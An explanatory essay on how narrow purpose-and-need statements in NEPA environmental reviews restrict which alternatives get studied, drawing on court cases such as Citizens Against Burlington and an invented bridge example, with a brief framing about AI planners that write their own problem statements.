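# Narrow purpose-and-need statements in NEPA review, and what they imply for AI planners

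## How a statement of purpose decides which alternatives get studied

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a United States law of 1969, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action, and the alternatives to it, before they take it. The law also affects many private and local projects, because they need a federal permit, approval or grant. For actions with significant effects, the agency writes a detailed report called an environmental impact statement (EIS). Every EIS includes a purpose-and-need statement, which briefly explains what the action should achieve and why. The agency rules out options that would not achieve the stated purpose before it compares environmental effects, so whoever words the purpose has a large say in which alternatives get studied. An AI planner (an AI system that turns a request into options for a person to approve) has the same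 influence when it writes the problem statement that its own options must meet.

### What NEPA requires

NEPA applies to federal actions, and granting a permit counts as one. A city that wants to dam a stream, for example, needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which licenses construction in many American waters. The Corps's decision on the permit is the federal action, even though the city will build and own the dam. The city is the applicant, and the Corps is the lead agency, which is responsible for the EIS. When several agencies are involved in a project, they choose the lead among themselves based on factors such as which has the power to approve the project and which knows most about its effects.

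How much study an action gets depends on how much harm it might do. The U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), a compilation with all amendments to July 2025, gives the wording in force until December 2026. It requires an agency to issue an environmental impact statement (EIS) when an action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the human environment. If the effect is not significant, or its significance is not yet known, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment. It writes neither document for types of action it has already classed as normally harmless.

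An EIS can be at most 150 pages long, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, not counting appendices. It covers the action's foreseeable effects, any harms that would be unavoidable if it went ahead, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. It also covers "a reasonable range of alternatives", including the no-action alternative, under which the agency refuses the permit or leaves the project unbuilt. Apart from no action, the alternatives have to be technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal".

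Whether an alternative is feasible is mostly a question of fact, which an outsider can dispute with an engineering report, but whether it meets the purpose depends on how someone chose to write the purpose statement. NEPA gives little guidance on that choice beyond saying that the statement should briefly summarize the "underlying" purpose and need.

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which amends NEPA, on December 3, 2026, according to CBS News's *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). The bill as introduced excluded more kinds of action from NEPA, changed the test for how much review an action needs, and gave agencies 180 days to revise their procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). The fight over the bill was partly about who controls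 the framing of a review. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from legal scholars to senators, Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026) listed "Letting Developers Define the Question" among the bill's twelve most harmful provisions.

NEPA prescribes a process but does not require any particular result. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court called the act's mandate to agencies "essentially procedural", and the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would write the same idea into the statute. Under NEPA, an agency that has studied the alternatives honestly may then pick the most damaging one, though other laws may prevent this. The list of alternatives matters so much because NEPA works by making officials and the public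 look at a comparison, and a list with only one real candidate gives them little to compare.

### Three questions in a fixed order

*Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (7th Cir. 1997), a federal appeals court decision about a reservoir for a small Illinois city, is the usual source for the order of questions an agency must answer when preparing an EIS. The agency first asks what the project's purpose is, then what the reasonable alternatives are given that purpose, and then how far to explore each one.

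The purpose comes first partly because nobody can tell whether an alternative is reasonable without knowing what it is supposed to do. But a flaw in the purpose then affects every later step, and careful work in those steps does not fix it. An agency can spend two years and several million dollars on an impeccable study of the remaining alternatives, and the study will contain nothing about the ones the purpose excluded. The court wrote, "The broader the purpose, the wider the range of alternatives; and vice versa." It also described the obvious abuse, in which an agency contrives a purpose so narrow that no competing alternatives remain.

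The least contentious decision is how deeply to study each alternative. Analysis takes time and money, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that an agency need not examine every conceivable option and should put its effort into the potentially feasible ones. An agency may therefore study two qualifying alternatives in quite different depth. When it eliminates an alternative for not meeting the stated purpose, it typically explains why in a few lines and doesn't analyze the alternative's effects. Judges let the agency make all of these decisions first and ask only whether it made them reasonably.

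### Why there has to be some limit

Agencies cannot study every alternative, and the litigation behind *Vermont Yankee* shows why. One dispute concerned a nuclear plant in Midland, Michigan, for which a utility, Consumers Power, had first applied in 1969. A group of opponents called Saginaw objected that the EIS had ignored energy conservation, which might reduce demand enough to make the plant unnecessary. An appeals court thought the licensing agency had dismissed this objection too easily, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed.

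The justices reasoned that the word "alternatives" needs defining, and that an impact statement becomes boilerplate unless "some notion of feasibility" limits what it covers. An EIS can leave options out and still be sound, since no agency has the time or money to cover everything "conceivable by the mind of man". Energy conservation, for example, could include an almost limitless range of measures that might reduce demand for a particular plant's power. The Court also thought it unfair to judge the agency by later knowledge. Few people in government had given conservation serious thought before the oil shortages of 1973. In August 1973, more than a year and a half after the draft EIS for Midland, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversaw NEPA, first hinted in its regulations at a need to consider conservation. By this reasoning, the range of alternatives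 grows as options become better known, and an omission that was excusable in 1972 might not be excusable ten years later.

Feasibility doesn't narrow the list enough, because many feasible things have nothing to do with the project. The D.C. Circuit's *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), a decision about an airport in Toledo, Ohio, illustrated this with a hypothetical utility that asks for permission to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. If alternatives weren't tied to a purpose, they could include licensing a reactor in Pecos, Texas, or importing hydropower from Quebec. Paying for research into cold fusion is perhaps unreasonable because the science is implausible. A reactor in Lake Placid, in northern New York, doesn't have that problem, and whether it is a reasonable alternative depends on the purpose of the Vernon reactor. Lake Placid might do equally well if the aim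 is to supply energy to New England, but it is a poor substitute if the aim is also to create jobs in Vernon.

The reactor has the same site, output and effect on the river in both versions, but one extra clause in the statement of purpose rules out a competing alternative. The court concluded that "the goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives."

In the court's example, creating jobs in Vernon is a purpose in addition to supplying energy, a detail the court did not pursue. If jobs in Vernon were the only purpose, the New York reactor would still be excluded, but a furniture factory in Vernon would qualify. Replacing one purpose with another removes some alternatives and adds others. Requiring options to serve a second purpose as well as the first can only remove alternatives, which makes it more useful to anyone who already has a project in mind.

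Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, attributed part of the problem to treating "purpose" and "need" as one thing. They defined a need as a lack of something or a condition that calls for relief, and a purpose as an end that somebody sets out to achieve. Their example was also a reactor. If a region is short of electricity, the need is for more generating capacity, and the EIS should compare ways of providing it. But an agency that merges the two terms can write that the "purpose and need" is to provide capacity, encourage the nuclear industry and stimulate regional growth, which changes the set of alternatives. They proposed that the need alone, described as objectively as possible, should determine the range of alternatives. The purpose would then explain why the agency preferred one of them.

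This view has much merit, since evidence can show whether a region is short of electricity but not whether it ought to have a nuclear industry. But it is hard to reconcile with the statute as later amended, because Congress now requires an alternative to meet both the purpose and the need. An aim stated in the purpose can therefore exclude an option that would fully meet the need.

### The filter, written out

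The mechanism is simple enough to state exactly. Let *F* be the set of feasible options. Let *C* be the set of screening criteria, meaning the single conditions that a reader can draw out of the purpose statement. An option qualifies if it meets all of them:

*Q*(*C*) = { *x* in *F* : *x* meets every criterion in *C* }

The agency chooses which alternatives to study from *Q*(*C*), the set of options that meet every criterion in *C*. It also studies the no-action alternative, which does not have to meet any criterion. Suppose the drafter adds a criterion to *C*, making a longer list *C′*. Any option that meets every criterion in *C′* also meets every criterion in *C*, so *Q*(*C′*) is contained in *Q*(*C*). Adding a criterion can therefore remove options from the set but cannot add any.

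An invented example shows how quickly a purpose statement can shrink the list of alternatives. A town has one two-lane bridge over its river, at Church Street, and it jams every morning. The county wants to build a four-lane bridge at Mill Road, a mile downstream, and needs a federal permit. Engineers identify twelve feasible ways to relieve the traffic. If the purpose is "to reduce rush-hour delay at the river", all twelve qualify. The county's draft adds five criteria: "to reduce rush-hour delay at the river by enabling more vehicles to cross each hour, on a crossing separate from the existing bridge, with at least four lanes, reaching the east bank at Mill Road, for no more than $200 million".

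| Option (invented) | More vehicles per hour | Separate from old bridge | Four lanes or more | At Mill Road | Within $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane bridge at Mill Road (the county's project) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-lane bridge at Mill Road | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Car ferry at Mill Road | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Four-lane bridge upstream at Quarry Road | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
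| Four-lane tunnel at Mill Road | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Widen the old bridge to four lanes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Replace the old bridge with a six-lane one on the same site | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Reversible third lane on the old bridge | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Commuter trains over the existing railway bridge | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Express buses over the old bridge | no | no | no | no | yes |
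| Rush-hour toll on the old bridge | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Staggered working hours at large employers | no | no | no | no | yes |

Adding the criteria one at a time, in the order of the county's sentence, reduces the number of options from twelve to one. The last column below instead shows how many options each criterion removes *alone*, meaning how many would come back if the drafter struck that criterion and kept the other four. For a criterion *c*, this number is the size of *Q*(*C* without *c*) minus the size of *Q*(*C*).

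| Criterion, in order of adding | Removed at this step | Options left | Removed by this criterion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (reduce rush-hour delay only) | – | 12 | – |
| More vehicles per hour | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Separate from old bridge | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Four lanes or more | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| At Mill Road | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Within $200 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The county's bridge and no action are all that remain for study.

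The step-by-step figures are a poor guide to which words matter because they depend on the order in which the phrases are applied. If "four lanes or more" is applied first, it removes seven options, and "more vehicles per hour" then removes none. The figures in the last column, which don't depend on the order, show that the lane count rules out the two-lane bridge and the ferry, the landing point rules out Quarry Road, and the budget rules out the tunnel.

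A criterion with a zero in that column can still help exclude options. "Separate from old bridge" scores zero only because the options that would otherwise return, the widened bridge and the replacement, also miss Mill Road. Removing that criterion and the Mill Road one together brings back those two options and the bridge at Quarry Road. When criteria overlap like this, a critic who gets only one of them removed may find that no options return. Pairs are therefore worth testing too, and five criteria make only ten pairs. The buses, the toll and the staggered hours involve no construction in the river, but each fails four criteria, so they return only if the county gives up every criterion except its budget.

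The county may still be acting in good faith, and its criteria may even be right. If the old bridge has closed during floods and left ambulances on the wrong bank, a separate crossing meets a real need. Four lanes might match the roads at either end. The count identifies which words in the statement need a reason. The budget cap is a slightly odd case, because the statute already requires alternatives to be economically feasible and every option in the table has passed that test. The cap repeats the test with a number the county chose.

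The filter is simpler than actual practice in some respects. Real purpose statements use words like "improve" and "adequate", which an agency can read strictly or loosely, and the statute requires a reasonable range of the qualifying alternatives, not all of them. These differences matter less than the test's yes-or-no form, which excludes an option that narrowly misses a criterion just as completely as one that falls far short. A two-lane bridge might deliver most of the relief with much less damage to the river, but if it narrowly misses a criterion, its effects are never compared with those of the county's bridge. When the only options left are the county's bridge and no action, all the harm to the river appears necessary to get any relief.

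### When the purpose is too broad

The natural fix is to broaden the statement, but it can become too broad. If the county had written "to improve life in the valley", the bridge would compete with a hospital on the west bank, cheaper housing near the factories, better schools, flood walls, and every combination of these in every size. Nobody could run the filter, because *F* would be too large to list. The D.C. Circuit has said that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one of the environmentally benign alternatives in its power would achieve them, because the EIS would then become "a foreordained formality". Nor may it define them so broadly that an infinite number of alternatives would achieve them, because the project "would collapse under the weight of the possibilities".

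An agency can handle a very large number of alternatives if they fall along a range. A plan to protect part of a national forest as wilderness has, in principle, infinitely many versions, from protecting none of the forest to protecting all of it, and the agency can study a few spread across that range. A purpose as vague as "life in the valley" offers no such range. The agency still has to pick a handful of alternatives, and outsiders have no grounds for objecting to its selection, so it can pick three weak rivals to the plan it prefers. An over-broad purpose can therefore give the drafter much the same control as a narrow one, but less visibly. "To reduce rush-hour delay at the river" works better than either because it specifies a measurable condition in an identifiable place and leaves open what to do about it.

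## When the agency adopts the applicant's goal as its own

The county in the Mill Road example needed five criteria to narrow twelve options to one. An applicant can often do the same by naming a place, if the lead agency accepts that place as part of the purpose. The main question in *Citizens Against Burlington*, the D.C. Circuit's 1991 decision about the Toledo airport, was whether an agency may include an applicant's chosen place in the purpose. Judges have since used the decision's test both to uphold and to reject purposes that came from applicants.

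### Seventeen sites and one airport

Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline, flew out of an old Second World War hangar at Baer Field in Fort Wayne, Indiana. It wanted a permanent hub and looked at seventeen sites in four midwestern states. It chose Toledo Express Airport for the quality of the local workforce, the airport's operating record and zoning, and the short distance to Detroit and Chicago. The Toledo-Lucas County Port Authority also wanted the hub, because more than fifty major companies had left the area in recent years and the area had lost over seven thousand jobs as a result. The Port Authority expected the hub to create a thousand jobs and, after three years, to add almost $68 million a year to the local economy.

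The plan's opponents lived near the airport or used Oak Openings, a park half a mile away with a tents-only campground and one of the world's twelve oak savanna communities. Cargo planes would make nights at the campground about 10 to 15 decibels louder.

The Port Authority needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to expand the airport, so the Port Authority was the applicant and the FAA was the lead agency. Burlington was formally neither, although the project existed to meet its needs.

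The FAA described five options in the EIS: the Port Authority's plan, other layouts at the same airport, other ways of routing planes there, other airports in and beyond Toledo (Baer Field among them), and no action. It briefly explained why it dropped three of these and studied only the Port Authority's plan and the no-action option in detail. The FAA defended the short list by arguing that the government should consider a wide range of alternatives when it owns a project, but may give substantial weight to the applicant's preferences about site and design when it only approves the project.

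The FAA approved the plan in July 1990. The opponents, organised as Citizens Against Burlington, asked the court to overturn the approval because the FAA had never studied Fort Wayne in depth.

### Judge Thomas's reasoning

Clarence Thomas, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, wrote for a two-judge majority. He began from the point, illustrated by his Vermont reactor example, that an action's goals determine which alternatives are reasonable. Because earlier cases had made the agency responsible for choosing which alternatives to study, he concluded that it must also define the goals on which that choice depends. He thought a court should uphold the agency's definition if it is reasonable, which means neither too narrow nor too broad.

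Between those limits, the agency has to "look hard" at what the parties to the application need and want. "Perhaps more importantly", it also has to look at what Congress wants, as far as it can tell from the laws that give it power.

In 1982 Congress told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 had left airlines to decide which cities to serve, and Thomas took this to mean that the market, not a federal planner, should decide where hubs go. So the FAA was supposed to help create hubs without choosing their locations, and in this case the Port Authority had chosen Toledo. The court concluded that the FAA had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo and thereby helping the city's economy. A hub anywhere else would not achieve that goal, so the FAA had no duty to study one.

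If the purpose had been "a cargo hub", every city on Burlington's list would have qualified. Adding "in Toledo" excludes all the others. The clause about the economy excludes nothing more, because any hub in Toledo would help Toledo, but it gives a reason for naming the city. The FAA also had to consider the four other airports in the Toledo area, which the goal did not exclude. It rejected them as too expensive and technically difficult, and partly because Burlington said it could not wait for them to expand.

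The court warned against goals that only one alternative can meet, yet it approved such a goal. Two qualifications in the warning explain why. The warning covers only goals that are "unreasonably" narrow, so narrowness alone breaks no rule. It also counts only alternatives "in the agency's power", and the FAA had no power to put a hub in Fort Wayne. But an agency that only issues permits almost never has the power to carry out an alternative itself. If the qualifications apply that generously, the warning provides very little protection in such cases.

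The weakest part of the opinion is its account of where the goal came from. Kirsch and Rippy compared the opinion with the EIS and found that the FAA had not used the word "goal". The agency had said its purpose was to review the airport's design for safety, efficiency and environmental effect, with particular attention to a longer runway, and to carry out its mandate to encourage cargo hubs. It had mentioned growth in Toledo only as a benefit of the project. The need for a longer runway at Toledo would exclude Fort Wayne, but the mandate to encourage hubs would not. Thomas had insisted that agencies, not judges, define goals, and that a court must judge an agency on the grounds the agency gave, but on Kirsch and Rippy's reading he defined the goal himself. He came close to conceding part of this later in the opinion, complaining that the FAA had never set out its transportation goals "with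 ideal coherence".

That complaint arose under a second law, the Department of Transportation Act, which allowed the FAA to approve a project that used parkland only if there was no "prudent and feasible" alternative to using it. The framing mattered even more here because this law, unlike NEPA, could have blocked the project. The court accepted that a hub in Fort Wayne might be feasible, but held that it was not a prudent alternative because it would not give the Toledo area a modern cargo hub. The definition of the goal thus excluded Fort Wayne from both the comparison in the EIS and the test meant to protect the campground.

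The court found one breach of the rules, over the consultant the Port Authority had picked to write the EIS, and otherwise upheld the approval. Thomas allowed that events might prove the FAA unwise, and said the court had decided only that the agency's judgment "was not uninformed".

### Judge Buckley's evidence

Judge James Buckley dissented on this point. He accepted that Toledo might be the only suitable site, but he thought neither the public nor the FAA could know that, because the FAA had not checked. In his view, Burlington was the dominant partner, and the FAA had traced the demand for the project to Burlington's business decision. He concluded that the EIS had to cover sites open to Burlington, whether in Toledo or elsewhere.

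He took his evidence from the FAA's own files and from letters that surfaced as the agency was finishing its review. The consultants Burlington hired to find a site had written a confidential report. The FAA did not summarise the report in the EIS, or say whether Burlington had let the agency see a copy. It relied on a letter in which the consultants described the choice of Toledo as their "overall business judgement". They did not claim that the other sixteen sites were unworkable.

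Burlington had also admitted, in its comments on the EIS, that it "would obviously have preferred to remain at Fort Wayne". A principal obstacle was money, since Toledo had put together a better funding package. But in April 1990 Fort Wayne's airport authority wrote to Burlington that a package like Toledo's was "totally feasible". Burlington answered in early May, the month the FAA published the final EIS. It praised the authority and said it would look to Fort Wayne for solutions if anything upset its commitment to Toledo.

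Newspapers reported that Burlington and Fort Wayne were talking again, and members of the public asked the FAA about it. When the FAA asked Burlington, the company's chief executive replied on June 27 that it had no "existing viable alternative" to Toledo. The FAA took this as confirmation and approved the project fifteen days later. The statement may well have been true, since Fort Wayne had no finished funding package in June 1990. But the FAA did not look into whether Fort Wayne could have had one by the time Burlington needed to move.

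Buckley argued that NEPA requires an agency to show "a degree of skepticism" toward self-serving statements by a project's main beneficiary, though he was careful not to call Burlington dishonest. Without that skepticism, a company can weigh the alternatives itself on purely economic grounds and then give the government a single proposal to accept or reject.

He also objected to how the FAA described the no-action alternative. The EIS counted the jobs and income that Toledo would lose if the hub were not built. But Burlington had no plans to shut down, so most of those jobs would stay in Fort Wayne or go to some other city. Its payroll was $8 million in Fort Wayne and would start at $9 million in Toledo. Thomas replied in a footnote that, by this logic, the FAA would have to discuss the effects on Peoria, Akron, Detroit and every other place on the consultants' list. The FAA could have avoided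 all that work by explaining in one sentence that Toledo's gain would largely be another city's loss.

### Could the FAA have judged Burlington's choice?

The majority's best practical argument, also in a footnote, is that taking Fort Wayne seriously would have required the FAA to review Burlington's business choices. The FAA had no expertise in this and no strong reason to get it right, because it has no shareholders to suffer from its mistakes. Congress wanted NEPA to make agencies more attentive to the environment and had shown no wish to turn them into entrepreneurs.

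This is a good reason for the FAA not to tell Burlington which city would be most profitable. But Buckley asked for an easier judgment, whether any other site was workable. The FAA had already made such judgments when it rejected the other Toledo airports. The majority listed Fort Wayne's drawbacks when it discussed the parkland: an antiquated airfield, a long distance from Burlington's main markets, too few workers nearby, and no financing. The FAA could have checked points like these and set them out for the public in a few pages.

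The majority did not discuss how the argument about incentives applies to people living near the airport. Burlington's shareholders would lose money on a badly placed hub, so the company's ranking of the sites is probably a good guide to cost. But noise near the runway would not hurt them financially, so the company had little reason to ask which of the seventeen sites would disturb the fewest people. NEPA exists to make agencies ask that question, but the FAA accepted Burlington's ranking without finding out which site that was.

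Thomas has a stronger argument about what the FAA could have done with a comparison of the sites, since it had no power to send Burlington to Fort Wayne. Buckley replied that the FAA could refuse to approve Toledo, as it had acknowledged when it made its decision, and that a cleaner workable site elsewhere would be a reason to refuse. He was right that it had this power, but using it would have been risky. Fort Wayne's money might never have arrived, and Burlington might have gone to a third city that was worse than either. The FAA could have used a comparison to judge how much was at stake in refusing, but not to predict what would happen afterward.

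The dissent also gives no rule for how many sites an agency must study. Full studies of seventeen sites would have been absurd, but the choice of which site to study was easy here because Burlington already operated in Fort Wayne and had said it would rather have stayed. On these facts, Buckley had the better argument. His position would be harder to defend if the applicant had never considered another site.

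### How general is a "general goal"?

The opponents had relied on the Seventh Circuit's *Van Abbema v. Fornell* (1986). Paul Fornell wanted to build a dock at Warsaw, Illinois, where trucks would tip coal onto a conveyor belt that loaded barges on the Mississippi. He planned to ship about 485,000 tons a year from a mine in Illinois to a power utility in Muscatine, Iowa. The trucks would make about 129 round trips a day through nature reserves where bald eagles spend the winter, and the dock would be in a historic district.

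The Army Corps of Engineers' district engineer decided that the permit was against the public interest. But the governor of Illinois favoured the dock, so under the Corps's regulations the decision moved up to the division engineer in Chicago. He granted the permit with conditions, including that Fornell plant 200 trees and repair an old brewery on the site. The Seventh Circuit agreed that the Corps did not need to write an EIS, but sent the case back because it could not tell from the record whether the Corps had properly examined the project's economics and alternatives.

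The opponents of the Toledo hub quoted the Seventh Circuit, which had said in Fornell that an agency must evaluate other ways to accomplish the "general goal" of an action, not just the ways a particular applicant can reach its own goals. For the dock in that case, the general goal was to get coal from the mine to the utility. The opponents said that the general goal in Toledo was to give Burlington a permanent hub, and that Fort Wayne could do this at least as well.

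The D.C. Circuit rejected this for two reasons. The first was that NEPA calls for alternatives to the "proposed action", which Thomas read as the federal action and not the applicant's project. Buckley objected that, taken literally, this makes the federal action only a yes or no to an application, so the only alternative is the other answer. Everyone in the case agreed that an EIS must contain more than that. According to Kirsch and Rippy, the CEQ had long told agencies to consider alternatives to the whole project whenever the rest of it could not go ahead without the federal permit. The comparison with Fornell's dock was also a little unfair, since the Seventh Circuit had been applying a different clause of NEPA, which also covers projects without an EIS and asks for alternatives to "recommended courses of action".

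The second reason is much harder to answer. Thomas asked how anyone is supposed to tell a general goal from a specific one, and who does the telling. The purpose of Fornell's project could have been any of these:

- to load coal at Warsaw
- to load coal from trucks onto barges somewhere on the Mississippi
- to get coal from this mine to this utility
- to supply the utility with fuel
- to supply Muscatine with electricity

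The second version allows other docks as alternatives, the third adds railways, and the fourth adds other mines. Under the fourth, the Corps might even have to study power stations that burn no coal. The Seventh Circuit chose the third, but the words "general goal" do not explain why it chose that version over a narrower or broader one. Thomas thought the Seventh Circuit's approach would leave judges to decide how broadly to define the goal, and he gave that decision to the agency.

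That settles who has the legal authority to decide, but an agency that copies the applicant's wording has in practice let the applicant decide. Kirsch and Rippy warned that, if the opinion meant what it appeared to mean, any applicant could limit the alternatives in an EIS to its own project and no action by announcing that it would accept no changes.

Toledo suggests a partial solution. Before Burlington chose an airport, it had decided what it needed in a hub and listed places that might provide it. An agency can ask an applicant what else it considered and treat the answer as evidence of what the applicant is trying to do. The resulting list is finite, and it does not depend on a judge's or an official's idea of how general a goal should be. The method works badly for an applicant tied to one place. A hub in Indiana would have been no use to the Port Authority, however well it suited Burlington.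 Much of the disagreement between Thomas and Buckley is about which party's goals should count.

### The landfill at Eagle Mountain

In the Ninth Circuit's *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management*, decided in November 2009 and amended in May 2010, an agency gave too much weight to an applicant's goals. The company Kaiser owned a disused iron mine in the Californian desert, within a mile and a half of Joshua Tree National Park. It planned to turn the mine into the largest landfill in the United States, taking up to 20,000 tons of rubbish a day for 117 years. Kaiser needed the public land around the mine, so it offered the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages that land, 2,846 acres of its own for 3,481 acres of public land.

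The BLM gave the project four purposes in the EIS:

- to meet the long-term demand for landfill space in Southern California
- to provide a long-term income from a landfill
- to find a profitable use for the by-products lying around the mine
- to plan the future of the Townsite, where the miners had once lived

Two of the three judges held that only the first purpose was the BLM's. They attributed the others to Kaiser because Kaiser would receive the income, owned the land where the by-products lay, and ran the Townsite and would benefit from its development.

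The BLM had studied six alternatives in detail, and all but the no-action alternative put a landfill at Eagle Mountain. Those five differed in the volume of waste, the access by road or rail, the land used and the treatment of the Townsite. The BLM had also considered diverting waste from landfills altogether, digging up and reusing old landfills, and building the new landfill somewhere else. The court said that options like these would have responded to the demand for landfill space, but the BLM had set them aside because they did not meet Kaiser's objectives. The court concluded that the purpose was so narrow "as to foreordain approval of the land exchange".

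An option had to serve all four purposes, so it mattered little that as many as three were private. The goal of using the by-products would alone have ruled out a site in another county, because a landfill there would not use the heaps of rock at Eagle Mountain. The number of alternatives did not decide the case either, since the FAA won with two and the BLM lost with six.

The majority said its ruling was consistent with the Toledo decision. It reasoned that an agency has to consider what an applicant wants, but that this is "a far cry" from letting the applicant's interests define the project, and that Thomas had put more weight on the views of Congress. The majority had more trouble with *City of Angoon v. Hodel*, a 1986 case from its own circuit about a company that wanted to move timber off its own land. A trial judge had replaced the Corps's purpose, a safe and cost-effective way to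 move that timber, with "commercial timber harvesting", and the Ninth Circuit had restored the Corps's version. The majority explained that the Corps's regulations at the time required it to look for alternatives that would satisfy the applicant's purpose. The Interior Department, which includes the BLM, had no such regulation, and under its newer handbook, staff were to write the BLM's own purpose and treat the applicant's as background. By this reasoning, an agency's own rules partly determine whether it may build its purpose around the applicant's.

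Stephen Trott wrote a long, exasperated dissent. Kaiser had first applied twenty years earlier, the record ran to more than 50,000 pages, and the company had spent over $50 million. Trott thought it illogical to separate Kaiser's purposes from the public's in a deal that benefited both. The BLM had spent twelve pages of the EIS on the shortage of landfill space in seven counties, and those pages did not mention Kaiser's profits. The BLM would also acquire habitat for the desert tortoise and other protected species. The majority had accepted that the BLM gave proper consideration to the public interest, as a separate law on land exchanges requires. Trott asked how the project could pass that test and then fail because its purpose was too private.

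The majority rightly answered that these are separate questions, and that Trott's reasoning amounted to saying that the ends justify the means. A landfill at Eagle Mountain could be in the public interest and still be worse than one somewhere else, and the BLM had not made that comparison.

Trott may have found a factual mistake in the majority opinion, though. The majority said that every alternative except no action required at least part of the land exchange. Trott described one of them, a smaller landfill on Kaiser's land only, as involving no exchange, and he quoted a county analysis that described it the same way. If that is correct, the BLM had studied a way to get a landfill without approving the exchange, and the purpose had not made approval inevitable. It had still limited the landfill alternatives to Eagle Mountain.

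The BLM treated the landfill inconsistently. The agency made it the main purpose when choosing alternatives, but the appraiser ignored it and valued most of the public parcels at about $77 an acre. The court rejected the appraisal as well. A public sanitation agency later agreed, on certain conditions, to pay more than $8,800 an acre for the landfill property, including the permits.

The ruling stood after the court refused to rehear the case at the end of July 2010, according to *9th Circuit declines to rehear National Parks & Conservation Assoc. v. BLM* (Middleton, 2010), a post for the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group.

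### When courts accept the applicant's goal

Less than three years later, in *Alaska Survival v. Surface Transportation Board* (2013), the same court, the Ninth Circuit, approved a purpose that came almost entirely from the applicant. The Alaska Railroad Corporation, which the state partly owns, planned to build 35 miles of track from Port MacKenzie to its main line near Wasilla. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, gave the purpose as providing rail service to Port MacKenzie and connecting it with the main line, which is very nearly a description of the project. Environmental groups objected that the board had adopted the railroad's goals and ignored the public's.

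The court relied mainly on the law that governs railways. That law requires the board to approve a new line unless it would be inconsistent with "the public convenience and necessity", and to exempt applicants from the full licensing procedure in many cases. The court read this as a decision by Congress to favour applicants. The board still had to give some thought to public need, but it had discretion over which needs to consider, and it had cited the state's funding and the port's wish for cheaper transport. Congress had given the BLM no comparable instruction to favour landfill companies.

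The board had split two to one, with Commissioner Mulvey dissenting because he thought the case for the line rested on little more than the port's hopes of attracting traffic. The court called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because shippers may not come to a port until it has a railway. The Port of Anchorage was only a mile and a half away across the water, but the court recalled that nineteenth-century Seattle had fought for its own line even though Tacoma, thirty miles away, already had one. But if a hope of future traffic is enough to establish a need, almost any port could establish one, and the court was in effect leaving the question to the board.

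The board had studied twelve ways of building the line, as well as no action. That seems generous compared with Toledo, but a purpose of bringing trains to Port MacKenzie rules out making better use of Anchorage or of trucks, however many routes the board compares. The opponents did not make much of this. The only missing option they named was a railway without a full-length road beside it, which the board had rejected on engineering grounds, not because of the purpose statement. The board had relied on the railroad's own account of modern construction, and the judges thought this reasonable because the railroad would build the line. Buckley would presumably have wanted an independent check. However, the Alaska opponents had offered no evidence that their option would work, whereas the evidence at Toledo included a letter from Fort Wayne.

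An agency has the strongest case for accepting an applicant's goal when it has no power to refuse. In 2007 the Forest Service bought 5,200 acres in North Dakota to protect the surroundings of Theodore Roosevelt's Elkhorn Ranch, but it acquired only the surface. About forty parties held rights to the minerals, and the owners of Elkhorn Minerals proposed to dig gravel from 24.6 acres. The Forest Service wrote its purpose statement on the assumption that the digging would go ahead. The stated purpose was to document concerns and effects and to set conditions for access and surface use.

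The conservation group that had beaten the BLM lost a later case, *National Parks Conservation Association v. United States* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Amit Mehta agreed that the Forest Service's statement of purpose assumed there would be a mine, but found nothing wrong with that. The deed of sale had reserved the gravel, and under North Dakota law the owner of the minerals may use as much of the surface as is reasonably necessary to extract them. An appeals court had already held that the Forest Service has no veto. Congress had also said, when it authorised the purchase, that the land's multiple uses should continue. Mehta added that the agency would have had a broader range of objectives to choose from if the government had owned the land outright.

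Thomas had said that an agency's goals should reflect its role in the decision. This makes good sense at Elkhorn, where the Forest Service could influence how the company dug but could not stop the digging without taking the company's property. It fits Toledo less well, because the FAA could have refused approval.

The Forest Service also looked well beyond its stated purpose. In July 2012 it halted the environmental review and signed an agreement to negotiate a swap of the gravel rights for other property. The owners withdrew after a year of little progress, but the agency kept trying for another fifteen months. It also considered buying the rights and, as part of the no-action alternative, taking them without the owners' consent. Neither a swap nor a purchase would have protected the ranch, because dozens of other owners could still have dug. Before approving the mine, the Forest Service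 explained in writing why each of these options would fail. The FAA's only such explanation for Fort Wayne repeated what Burlington had told it.

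## When separate needs are joined so that one project alone meets them

At Eagle Mountain, the BLM could have looked for landfill space in another county and planned the future of the miners' Townsite separately. It did not study that combination, because one project had to serve all four purposes. Some of those purposes were private, but an agency can exclude alternatives in the same way when the needs are real and entirely public. If it requires a single project to meet two needs, it rules out every pair of smaller measures that would meet them separately.

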